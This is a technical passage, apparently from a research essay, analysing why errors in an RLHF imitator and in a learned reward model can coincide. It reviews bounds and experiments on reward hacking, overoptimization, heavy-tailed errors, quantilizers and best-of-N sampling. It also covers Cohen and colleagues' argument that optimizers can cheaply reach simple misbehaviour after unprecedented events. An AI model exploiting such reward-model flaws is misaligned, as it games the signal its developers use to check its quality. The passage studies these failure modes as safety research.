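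This example also shows why a developer cannot measure the two effects separately and add them. Replacing τ with π₀ moves 0.1% of the probability. Applying the reward error to τ would move 0.015%, but applying it to π₀ moves almost 13%. In *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, Cvetković and Lie (2025) bound the effects of a wrong prior and a wrong likelihood, which correspond here to the imitator and the reward model. They note that the two bounds can be combined for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The second bound must then start from the distribution that the first error has already altered. They also prove that sensitivity to either error generally increases as the posterior becomes more concentrated, which roughly corresponds to a smaller β.

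*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) offers evidence on how realistic the two errors in the example are. Nobody can measure δ directly for human text, because its true probabilities are unknown. LeBrun and colleagues instead trained a GPT-2 model on web text and treated its output as the language to imitate, so they could calculate the true probability of every sentence and measure δ directly. They then trained other models on samples of that output. These models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, especially rare ones. Training on 30 million samples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

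The missing probability went to malformed text. The researchers swapped, deleted, inserted and replaced tokens in genuine sentences up to 30 times, and the imitator came to overestimate the probability of the corrupted sentences. Some underestimation of genuine sentences is inevitable, since the average of δ over samples from τ is −KL(τ‖π₀), which cannot be positive. This does not explain why the imitator underestimated rare sentences more, or why the excess probability went to corrupted ones. The models were small by current standards and imitated another model rather than people, so the size of the effect may differ for a modern imitator.

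A reward model can also easily make large errors on rare responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the labeller prefers the third response in that one comparison. If that happens, a reward model with no limit on its scores places the third response infinitely far above the first, and the optimized policy chooses it at any β, provided the imitator gives it nonzero probability.

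Real reward models share features across responses and do not train to convergence, so their errors are finite. The errors in the example also arise by chance, and the extra labels that an overweighted response receives would reduce them.

### Why zero correlation is not enough

When both errors fall on verse, δ and e are perfectly correlated, so a developer who could measure the correlation would have some warning. Other coincident errors have a correlation of zero. Suppose both errors are zero on 99% of π°. On the remaining 1%, δ is +3 or −3 and e/β is +3 or −3, with independent signs, so that all four combinations are equally likely. (Adding a constant to δ so that the imitator's probabilities sum to one would change nothing.)

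| δ and e/β | Share of π° | Weight multiplied by | Share of π̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 99% | 1 | 49.4% |
| Both +3 | 0.25% | 403 | 50.3% |
| Opposite signs | 0.5% | 1 | 0.25% |
| Both −3 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.0003% |

Half of the optimized policy's output comes from responses that make up 0.25% of the ideal policy's output. If each error instead fell on its own 1% of responses, independently of the other, the correlation would still be zero, but both errors would be positive on only 0.0025% of π°. The optimized policy would give those responses 0.85% of the time, and the loss would be 0.38β instead of 2.33β.

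The explanation is that gains and losses of probability are lopsided. Where both errors are positive, the weight of a response rises 403-fold. Where both are negative, its weight can fall only to zero, which frees very little probability because the response was rare to begin with. For small enough errors, the same point appears in the expansion

KL(π̂‖π°) = κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + κ₄/8 + …

Here κ₂ is the variance of u = δ + e/β, and the cumulants κ₃ and κ₄ reflect the skew of its distribution and the heaviness of its tails. The correlation between δ and e affects κ₂. κ₄ rises when δ and e tend to be large on the same responses, even if their signs are independent. Correlation was sufficient for normal distributions because their cumulants beyond the second are zero.

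The sign of the correlation can even be misleading. In the earlier example with two common responses and a rare one, the correlation was −0.88 when weighted by τ. If the three responses are equally good and β = 1, the optimized policy gives the rare one 24% of the time, although people would give it 0.1% of the time. The policy would give it 1.3% of the time if the imitator had matched the demonstrators. A check before optimization would still be reassuring, because the average reward error is 0.003 on human responses and −0.16 on the imitator's.

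### When does true reward fall?

In the last few examples r* is constant, so every policy has the same expected true reward. The whole loss comes from moving away from what people would write. If r* is accurate and rates verse as highly as prose, a policy that answers in verse 13% of the time gives no worse answers, though it might annoy users.

True reward falls only if the responses that optimization favours are worse according to r*. Suppose the true reward is −2 for verse and 0 for everything else, but the reward model still gives verse a 5, an error of 7. The optimized policy again produces verse 13% of the time, and its expected true reward is −0.26, compared with −0.002 under the imitator. If one model's error fell on verse and the other's on letters, and letters also had a true reward of −2, the optimized policy's expected true reward would be about −0.0006.

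More generally, as a developer optimizes harder by increasing 1/β, expected true reward changes at the rate

Cov_π̂(r̂, r*) = Var_π̂(r*) + Cov_π̂(e, r*).

True reward falls only when the reward model overrates bad responses strongly enough to outweigh the variance in true reward. The imitation error does not appear in the formula, but it affects how much weight each response has in the variance and covariance, which can change whether true reward rises or falls. In the bridge example, true reward initially changes at a rate of −0.17 with the actual imitator. If the imitator had matched the demonstrators, the rate would be +0.01, so gentle optimization against the same flawed reward model would have slightly improved the answers. By β = 1, true reward has fallen in both cases, from 0.30 to −0.04 with the actual imitator and from 0.46 to 0.30 with a perfect one.

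Shang and colleagues tested whether information about the policy helps predict how useful a reward model will be. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models, with a separate reward model standing in for true reward. Standard accuracy was a weak predictor of improvement. It usually predicted improvement better when the researchers ignored errors in which the worse response still scored below the policy's average. Weighting each comparison by the policy's probability of giving the responses did not consistently help. In the main experiments, no measure had a correlation above 0.4 with improvement.

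The weighting result is only weak evidence that the imitator's probabilities don't matter, because Shang and colleagues used the average probability per token (a geometric mean) rather than the probability of the whole response, partly to avoid a bias against long responses. Averaging makes rare and common responses look much closer in probability than they are. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a thousandfold difference in probability becomes a difference of only 7%.

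## Which guarantees rely on independent errors?

Several published theorems bound the damage that a flawed reward model can do, and others show that a KL penalty does not bound it. The main theorems do not assume that the imitator's error δ and the reward error e are independent of each other. Some assume that e is independent of the true reward r*. Others need no independence assumption, because they start from the reward error on the imitator's own responses. Coincident errors do the most harm when a developer applies one of these theorems after measuring reward error only on human responses.

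### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study what happens to true reward when a developer optimizes r̂ under a KL penalty. The outcome depends largely on whether the error is heavy-tailed over the imitator's responses, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Their first theorem is that if a quantity is heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence can allow an arbitrarily large increase in its average. To prove this, they pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of values above t to c/t. Those values all exceed t, so the average rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which the probability rose, and it shrinks to zero as t grows.

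For example, suppose the imitator's responses have an error above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Raising the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 2,000 increases the average error by 7.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.0095. With a threshold of one million, increasing the average by 7.5 requires a divergence of only 0.00014. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0095 could raise its average by at most 0.14. This fits the second theorem, that limiting KL divergence also limits the average of a light-tailed quantity.

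The third theorem extends the first to language models, which build a response one token at a time. If true reward is light-tailed and the error makes learned reward heavy-tailed, some policies have very large learned reward, almost no KL divergence from the imitator and no more true reward than the imitator. None of these three theorems requires independence. They prove that such policies exist, though training may not find them. The closed form for π̂ does not apply in this case because its normalizing constant Z is infinite at every β.

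The imitation error matters because these theorems concern the tail of the reward error over the imitator's responses, which can be heavier than the tail over human responses. Suppose the reward error x on human responses has the light-tailed density e^(−(x−1)) for x ≥ 1. Suppose also that the imitator produces the most overrated responses too often, so that the density on its responses is 3/x⁴. Then δ = x − 4·log x + 0.10, which for large errors grows almost as fast as the reward error. The KL divergence between τ and π₀ is below 0.3 in both directions, yet the probability that the imitator's response has an error above t is 1/t³, as in the example above. A developer who checked only the tail on human responses would wrongly conclude that the KL penalty was enough.

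A model with a limited context length has finitely many possible responses, so strictly speaking its errors cannot be heavy-tailed. They could still look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, which is the practical concern. Kwa and his coauthors scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with high reward. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The divergence is so large because Llama almost never produces that sequence. It would be much smaller for a sequence that the imitator already overweighted.

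### Errors independent of true reward

The fourth theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* is more reassuring. If e and r* are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and r* has no upper limit, then expected true reward grows without limit as β shrinks. (The formal statement omits independence, but the paper's discussion includes it. It is necessary, since if e were −2r*, learned reward would be −r* and optimization would make responses worse.)

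In the closed form, the weight exp(r̂/β) is the product of exp(r*/β) and exp(e/β). If e is independent of r* under the imitator, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so normalization removes it. The optimized policy then has exactly the same distribution of true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, although the error still adds to the KL divergence.

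This independence is between the reward model's error e and the true reward r*, not between e and the imitation error δ, but imitation error can destroy it. Suppose human responses divide equally among four types: good and overrated, good and underrated, bad and overrated, and bad and underrated. Whether the reward model overrates a human response is then independent of the response's quality. If the imitator produces the bad, overrated type 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, only a third of its overrated responses are good, compared with half of its underrated ones.

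Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. Both assume that the error e is independent of the true reward r*. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of r*, the average true reward of the kept responses eventually returns to the imitator's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and r* has no upper limit, that average grows indefinitely.

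A counterexample in the paper shows that independence can't be weakened to requiring only that the reward model be unbiased, meaning that e averages zero at every level of true reward. True reward has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. At a threshold of 6, ordinary responses with large errors outnumber responses whose true reward is 6 or more by over a million to one. The selected responses have an average true reward of about 0.4, compared with 1.3 if the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere.

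As the threshold rises further, average true reward levels off at 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, which is wrong because a higher true reward still helps ordinary responses pass the threshold. The conclusion still holds, since average true reward would have kept rising if the errors were independent.

More recent work tries to drop the independence assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that when goal and error are both light-tailed, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. Both are also light-tailed in the counterexample, but there dependence puts a ceiling on improvement that would otherwise be unlimited. The two results are compatible only if the theorem excludes such cases or treats a ceiling and unlimited improvement as the same kind of effect.

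A classification based on correlation could treat the counterexample the same as normal, independent error, even though the difference would matter a great deal to a developer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for example, distinguishes a weak regime, in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the top-scoring candidates, from a strong one, in which it turns negative. The correlation fades to zero both in the counterexample and when the error is normal and independent.

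### Why independence does not match the measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) tested how true reward changes as optimization proceeds. Human labels are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

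They compared the results with a simple model in which the error is independent of true reward and both are normally distributed. Then

E[r* | r̂] = E[r*] + (r̂ − E[r̂])·Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(e)).

If true reward and the error have equal variance, true reward rises on average by half a point for each additional point of learned reward. A larger error makes this increase smaller but never negative, so true reward should never fall as learned reward rises. In the experiments, however, gold reward first rose and then fell. It followed d(α − β′d) when the policy returned the best-scoring of several samples, and d(α − β′·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β′ are fitted constants unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution from the one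 they assumed or some other effect is involved.

Correlation between normally distributed quantities cannot explain the pattern either. If e and r* are jointly normal under the imitator, the rate of change from the previous section, Var(r*) + Cov(e, r*), stays the same however hard the developer optimizes. True reward is then linear in both 1/β and d. A strong negative covariance would make true reward fall from the start, but no value of the covariance would make it rise and then fall. The relation between error and true reward must therefore change as optimization proceeds, for example because the highest-scoring responses are of a different type from the rest.

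*Catastrophic Goodhart* offers a similar explanation for overoptimization. Reward models appear to be light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors would not cause it, so error and true reward are probably dependent. The paper suggests that policies optimized for high error may activate features of the reward model that people dislike. It also mentions that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open models lack.

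None of this is direct evidence about δ, but one of Gao and colleagues' findings bears on it. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between learned and gold reward was nearly the same. If the larger model was the better imitator, as seems likely, this suggests that imitation error was not the main cause of overoptimization in their experiments. But they compared only two sizes and did not measure how closely either policy matched the demonstrators. Any error the gold model shared with the smaller reward models would also count as true reward, which would hide some of the errors the imitator was most likely to share.

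They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It changed how far the policy moved from the initial one, but not its gold reward at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that also depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of responses relevant. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in true reward over the base policy is at most

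σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit holds because no policy within a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K). The second holds because M comparisons are informative only about the responses they include, which number at most 2M, so the gain cannot exceed the expected value of the best relevant response. If a fraction p = 1/1000 of responses is relevant to each prompt, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and ten times as many raise the limit to only 4.2. Increasing K beyond about log(pM) adds no benefit and risks overoptimization.

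This theorem makes two other independence assumptions. The developer must choose which responses to compare without knowing their true rewards, and the base policy must be "reward-blind", meaning its choices are independent of true reward. A real imitator is not reward-blind, because demonstrators mostly write what they think is good. An imitator that overweights bad responses would not be reward-blind either.

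The upper limit covers any way of using the comparisons, so within the theoretical model it holds however the reward model errs. It limits how much optimization can help but not how much it can harm. The matching lower bound applies to a base policy and a reward model that the researchers construct for the proof.

In their experiments, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. The policy and the learned reward models all came from the Qwen3 family, while the gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama derivative. The formula therefore fits a case where the imitator and reward model share a lineage, but the experiments did not compare this with a case where the lineages differ, so the effect of sharing a lineage remains unknown.

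### Capping how often a response appears

Another approach is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks the responses of a base distribution by learned reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%, so it gives no response more than 100 times as often as the base distribution does. For any measure of harm that is never negative, its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, however harm relates to learned reward.

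A KL penalty does not cap how much more likely a policy can make a response. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy made some responses 500 million times as likely with almost no KL divergence.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates and extends Taylor's theorems with human demonstrations as the base distribution. Suppose the reward model overrates human responses by at most k on average and never underrates a response by more than c. Then the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected learned reward minus

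k/q + (1 − q)·c/q.

The second term is necessary because underestimates can cancel overestimates in the average. Suppose the reward model overrates the top-scoring 10% of responses by 9 points and underrates the rest by 1. Its average error on the base distribution is zero, so k = 0. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only overrated responses, so its true reward is 9 points below its learned reward, which is exactly the gap the formula allows when c = 1. If there were no limit on how much the reward model could underrate responses, only pure imitation would have a guarantee.

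The guarantee holds however error and true reward depend on each other, but the cap is relative to the base distribution. A quantilizer built from a language model samples from the imitator π₀, not from τ, so all of the imitator's overweighting carries over. In the earlier example, people give a rhyming answer once in a million times and the imitator gives one once in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give verse at most 0.01% of the time if it were based on human responses, but could do so up to 10% of the time if it were based on the imitator.

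Carey points out that trained quantilizers have only samples from the base distribution and only approximate the ideal quantilizer, so the guarantee may not cover them. He tested some on three simulated control tasks, training each to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Because the demonstrations are ranked before imitation begins, the reward model never scores the imitator's mistakes. The drawback is less training data. When the task was to make a one-legged robot hop, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 learned from about 38 of the 3,835 demonstrations.

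All the quantilizers had higher true reward than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. The q = 0.01 quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

Best-of-N sampling, in which the developer draws N responses from the imitator and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, has a similar cap. A response can win only if it is among the N samples, so the probability of returning it is at most N times its probability under the imitator. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the shortfall in true reward using the mean squared reward error on the imitator's responses, ε² = E_π₀[e²]. One term in the bound shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more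 likely to contain a good response. The other, √(N·ε²), grows with N because selection finds more of the reward model's mistakes.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model's only error is to give a perfect score to a worthless response that makes up one in 10,000 of the imitator's outputs. Then ε is 0.01. With N = 10,000, the second term is 1, the full range of the rewards. The actual risk is also high, because the worthless response has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample. If people give this response only once in a million times, a developer who measured the error on human responses would find ε = 0.001 and expect a loss of at most about 0.1 from this term. The theorem would still be true, but it requires the error measured on the imitator's outputs.

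The other term depends on coverage, which measures how much probability the imitator gives to responses worth finding. For a comparison policy π*, it is the average of π*/π₀ under π*, so a larger number means worse coverage. If π* always gives one excellent answer, coverage is one divided by the imitator's probability of that answer. If people give the answer 5% of the time but the imitator gives it only 0.05% of the time, the coverage figure is 2,000 instead of 20. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of the square root of the product of this figure and ε². With the same ε, the hundredfold increase in the coverage figure therefore makes the best possible guarantee ten times weaker. Imitation errors in both directions matter, because giving bad responses too much probability raises ε² and giving good ones too little worsens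 coverage.

### Correlation measured on the imitator's responses

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation between learned and true reward under a base policy, which in RLHF is the imitator. They define reward hacking as optimization that leaves true reward below the base policy's. Let γ be the correlation, and measure gains in standard deviations under the imitator. Then for any policy π that gives only responses the imitator can give,

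gain in r* ≥ (1/γ)·[gain in r̂ − √((1 − γ²)·χ²(π‖π₀))].

The χ² divergence is the average of π/π₀ under π, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy greatly increases the probability of a rare response.

The bound does not require independent errors. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the imitator, learned reward equals γ times true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − γ². Linear regression makes the remainder uncorrelated with true reward, however the two rewards are related. A policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − γ²)·χ²), and subtracting this from the gain in learned reward gives the bound.

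The guarantee is conservative and weakens quickly as optimization raises learned reward. Suppose γ is 0.8 and learned reward is normally distributed under the imitator. When KL-regularized optimization has raised learned reward by one standard deviation, the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.27 standard deviations in true reward. Beyond about 1.3 standard deviations, it guarantees no gain. At 2 standard deviations, it allows true reward to fall by 3 standard deviations, although true reward would have risen by 1.6 if the two rewards were jointly normal.

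Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence. For systems that act over many steps, they apply it to the distribution of situations and actions that a policy reaches, because small changes in each action can lead to very different situations. For a chatbot that gives a single response, this is the distribution of responses. In their RLHF experiment, where a larger reward model stood in for true reward, the imitator scored 16.37 and optimization without a penalty scored 9.16. The best χ² penalty reached 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, a difference of 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs.

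Coincident errors do not invalidate the theorem if γ comes from the imitator's responses. But the theorem measures improvement over the imitator, so it does not count the imitator's existing faults as losses. A penalty for moving away from π₀ also does little to discourage a policy from giving more of what π₀ already overweights. In the verse example, a policy that gives verse 13% of the time has a χ² divergence of about 17 from the imitator, but about 17,000 from the human distribution. The corresponding KL divergences are 0.5 and 1.4. A stricter penalty cannot correct an error in π₀ itself. The next section covers a theorem about Bayesian imitators that exposes a related weakness.

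### From human responses to the imitator's

The bounds that need no independence share a simple step. The optimized policy's average reward error is the average of (π̂/π₀)·e over the imitator's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

|E_π̂[e]| ≤ √(E_π₀[e²]·(1 + χ²(π̂‖π₀))).

Neither δ nor τ appears in this formula. If the imitator overweights the responses that the reward model misjudges, E_π₀[e²] already includes the effect. Huang and colleagues use the same inequality to analyse an alternative to best-of-N that penalizes χ² divergence.

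A developer who has measured the error only on human responses knows E_τ[e²] instead. The covariance identity from the previous section, applied to e², relates the two:

E_π₀[e²] = E_τ[e²] + Cov_τ(π₀/τ, e²).

If δ and e were independent over human responses, the covariance would be zero, and the developer could use the figure for human responses unchanged. Zero correlation between them would not be enough, because the covariance involves the square of e. The covariance also includes responses that the imitator overweights and the reward model underrates, although optimization tends to suppress those.

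Without independence, the general bound is

E_π₀[e²] ≤ max(π₀/τ)·E_τ[e²],

where max(π₀/τ) is the largest factor by which the imitator overweights any response. The limit on the optimized policy's average error therefore grows with the square root of that factor. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz a second time replaces the largest factor with an average one, 1 + χ²(π₀‖τ), but it requires the average fourth power of the reward error, which depends even more on rare, extreme mistakes.

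The verse example shows how much the choice of distribution matters. At β = 1, the optimized policy's average reward error there was 0.65.

| What the developer uses | Upper bound on the average error |
|---|---|
| Squared error on the imitator's responses | 0.66 |
| Squared error on human responses, and the largest value of π₀/τ | 0.66 |
| Fourth power of the error on human responses, and χ²(π₀‖τ) | 0.79 |
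| Squared error on human responses, assuming that δ and e are independent | 0.02 |

The last figure is about 30 times too small, entirely because it assumes independence. The second and third rows avoid this error only because they use information about π₀/τ, which a developer usually cannot obtain. KL(τ‖π₀), which is only 0.001 here, cannot replace that information.

Measuring reward error on the imitator's responses also makes rare mistakes easier to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a verse answer, a developer needs about 3,000 responses from the imitator, compared with about 3 million from humans. The estimate of E_π₀[e²] will still be too low if the judges share the reward model's mistake.

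## Can the errors coincide without any shared data?

The causes covered so far all depend on something the two models share, such as gaps in the same data, the same labellers or the same backbone. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe a cause that needs none of these. They argue that in unfamiliar situations, a good imitator gives too much probability to simple behaviour, and that behaviour which nearly maximizes a simple reward is itself simple. The imitator then gives too much probability to the behaviour that optimizing the reward produces, even if the reward has nothing to do with the imitator's data.

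### Prediction over programs

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that no computer could run. It considers every program that might have produced the demonstrators' actions and gives each program ν a prior weight w(ν) = 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s as a formal version of Occam's razor. After a history h, a program's weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to h:

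w(ν|h) ∝ w(ν)·ν(h).

The imitator's prediction for the next action a is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions:

π₀(a|h) = Σ w(ν|h)·ν(a|h).

Another measure of complexity is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces x in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has a low K, while the results of a million coin flips almost always have a K of about a million.

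This imitator is very accurate on average. If some program describes the demonstrators' policy τ, the weighted average includes that program, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−K(τ)) times the probability that the demonstrators would. KL(τ‖π₀) is then at most K(τ) bits over an entire lifetime, and the error per action shrinks towards zero. But the same reasoning applies to every other program, including ones that describe behaviour the demonstrators would never show.

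### Why simple misbehaviour stays possible

Suppose program A describes the demonstrators perfectly. Program B behaves exactly like A until an event E first happens, and always takes action X after that. If B is 20 bits longer than A, its weight starts at about one millionth of A's. Demonstrations without E cannot reduce this ratio, no matter how many there are, because the two programs make identical predictions until E happens.

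Now E happens, and an optimizer wants to take action X 100 times in a row. Suppose the demonstrators would take it with a probability of only 0.1% at each step. With just these two programs, the KL cost in nats (units of natural logarithm) would be:

| Action | Cost relative to the imitator | Cost relative to the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Second | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Third | 0.7 | 6.9 |
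| Fourth to hundredth, combined | 0.001 | 670 |
| Total | 13.9 | 691 |

The penalty relative to the imitator stops growing because each X is evidence for program B. After two X's, A and B have about the same weight. After four, B has nearly a million times A's weight, and the imitator assigns high probability to another X. The total penalty is 13.9 nats, or 20 bits, which is the difference in length between the two programs.

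Simple misbehaviour is therefore the hardest for the imitator to rule out. If X were a complicated plan that added 100 bits to the program, its weight would start at 2^(−100), and the optimizer would incur a penalty of 69 nats.

A policy that nearly maximizes a simple reward is also simple in this sense, even if its actions look intricate. A program for it can contain the reward function and an instruction to search possible plans for one that scores well, instead of a list of the actions. A short program could define perfect play in chess this way. No computer could finish running it, but K does not depend on running time.

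Real neural networks do not average over all programs. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's suggestion that networks generalize well because they approximate this preference for short programs, but treat its relevance to real systems as something to test.

### Theorem 1

The theorem concerns an agent that maximizes a utility function U, which gives a whole history a score between 0 and 1. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any value below the highest expected utility that the agent could achieve from that point. Then some policy π has expected utility above v and satisfies

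KL(π‖π₀) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p(h)) + d bits,

where p(h) is the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. It does not depend on the event or the length of the agent's life. The KL divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, under whatever observations make it largest. (Cohen and colleagues print a looser bound, with the sum divided by log 2, but their proof gives this one. One bit is about 0.69 nats.)

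The proof generalizes the example of programs A and B. Let π* be a policy that the search returns if it stops at the first one worth more than v. For every program ν, construct a program ν′ that behaves like ν until E happens and like π* afterwards. ν′ needs extra code only to recognize E, compute U and run the search, so it is at most Δ bits longer than ν, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound. The prior weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.

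The history up to E does not change this ratio, because ν and ν′ have made the same predictions. Together, the modified programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and all of them now predict π*. So π₀(y) > 2^(−Δ)·π*(y) for every course of action y. Taking logarithms and averaging over π* gives the bound.

The term K(v·p(h)) is the least intuitive. The search can improve its estimate of a policy's value indefinitely without ever determining the exact value, so it needs a target at which to stop. Cohen and colleagues point out that v can be any value below the optimum, so it can be chosen to make the product a simple number. The term can still grow with the length of the history, but only slowly. If the history had a probability of 2^(−1,000,000,000), specifying the target's order of magnitude would take about 30 bits plus some overhead, and specifying the target to within 1% would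 take about seven more.

An agent with no urgent task can also imitate π₀, using none of its KL budget, until something unprecedented happens, and then use the whole budget at once.

The theorem doesn't show that the number of nats required is small in practice. In an ordinary programming language, 50 characters of code take up 400 bits, or 277 nats, far more than the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in the experiment below. The bound is restrictive only if developers allow more than 277 nats or if the imitator's "language" can describe the event and the reward very concisely.

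Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. If the anchor were a perfect copy of demonstrators who would never take the highest-scoring action, a 1% limit on total variation distance would still let the policy give that action a 1% probability. Any finite limit on KL divergence would rule the action out.

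### How slowly more data helps

As demonstrations accumulate, fewer events remain unprecedented, so the simplest of them becomes more complex and K(E) rises. Proposition 2 states that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm.

The proof uses the event "time step T arrives", which is about as complex as the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of ten billion, have very short descriptions, so a simple event always lies ahead. No agent could wait that long, but closer events are also simple. After t steps of history, there is always a power of two between t and 2t, and specifying it takes about log₂(log₂ t) bits plus some overhead. Increasing t from a billion to a trillion raises log₂(log₂ t) from 4.9 bits to 5.3.

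A step count is an artificial trigger for a change in behaviour. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since developers with enormous datasets still find their cars encountering unprecedented road conditions all the time.

### What simplicity does to the two errors

Suppose the utility is a learned reward r̂, and the policy in the theorem always gives a response y that the demonstrators would almost never give. The proof implies that π₀(y) > 2^(−Δ), so the imitation error satisfies

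δ(y) > log(1/τ(y)) − 0.69·Δ.

If people would give y once in a trillion times and Δ is 20 bits, then δ(y) is at least 13.8 nats, so the imitator overweights y by a factor of about a million or more.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward error is large on the same response; the theorem does not prove it. They support the assumption with earlier work, including a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that when resources are limited, maximizing a measure that omits some of what matters can be arbitrarily bad. If r̂ were accurate, the theorem would be good news, because excellent new behaviour would also incur little penalty.

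Under that assumption, the errors coincide even if the two models share no data, labellers or network, and even if a programmer wrote r̂ by hand. The errors need not be positively correlated across all responses. The imitator overweights many kinds of simple behaviour, and most of them may score badly, but optimization selects the ones that score well.

As in the verse example, a KL limit relative to the imitator cannot prevent this, because for any policy π,

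KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖π₀) + E_π[δ].

Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 is an extreme case. Suppose the demonstrators (τ) never give a certain response, while the imitator (π₀) and the optimized policy (π) both give it 0.5% of the time. Then KL(τ‖π₀) is about 0.005 and KL(π‖π₀) is zero, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

The theorem is harder to apply to RLHF if the learned reward model is not a simple function. A model with 7.5 billion parameters takes up 120 billion bits at 16 bits each, and the bound would be useless if K(U) were close to that. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in their main example, where the agent observes its rewards and the utility function only adds them up. The search then relies on the Bayesian mixture to predict the rewards.

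The same proof works for any simple policy, with the policy's complexity replacing K(U) and the value term. For a single response, the optimizer then needs only a reward model that happens to overrate something simple, such as a refusal or an empty answer.

### Would a shared backbone lower the cost further?

Cohen and colleagues do not discuss a shared backbone, so the following is an inference from their proof, not a theorem. The program ν′ is a modified copy of ν. If ν already computes most of what the reward depends on, ν′ can reuse that code, and the relevant quantity becomes the number of extra bits needed to specify the reward given the imitator, rather than K(U). Specifying the reward would take fewer extra bits if the imitator and reward model shared a backbone than if they were unrelated, so the optimizer could reach high learned reward with a smaller KL divergence.

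A language model's internal activations appear to contain much of what a reward model computes. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear model (about 270,000 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B) to predict from these activations whether the language model's answer was correct. When they used it to choose the best of several answers to problems from the MATH dataset, the chosen answer was correct 57.5% of the time, averaged over three language models and three sample sizes. The best of six public reward models, which had about 7 to 13 billion parameters each, reached 52.9%. Those reward models had not all trained on the same problems, but a version of one that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the experiment's own data reached 51.1%.

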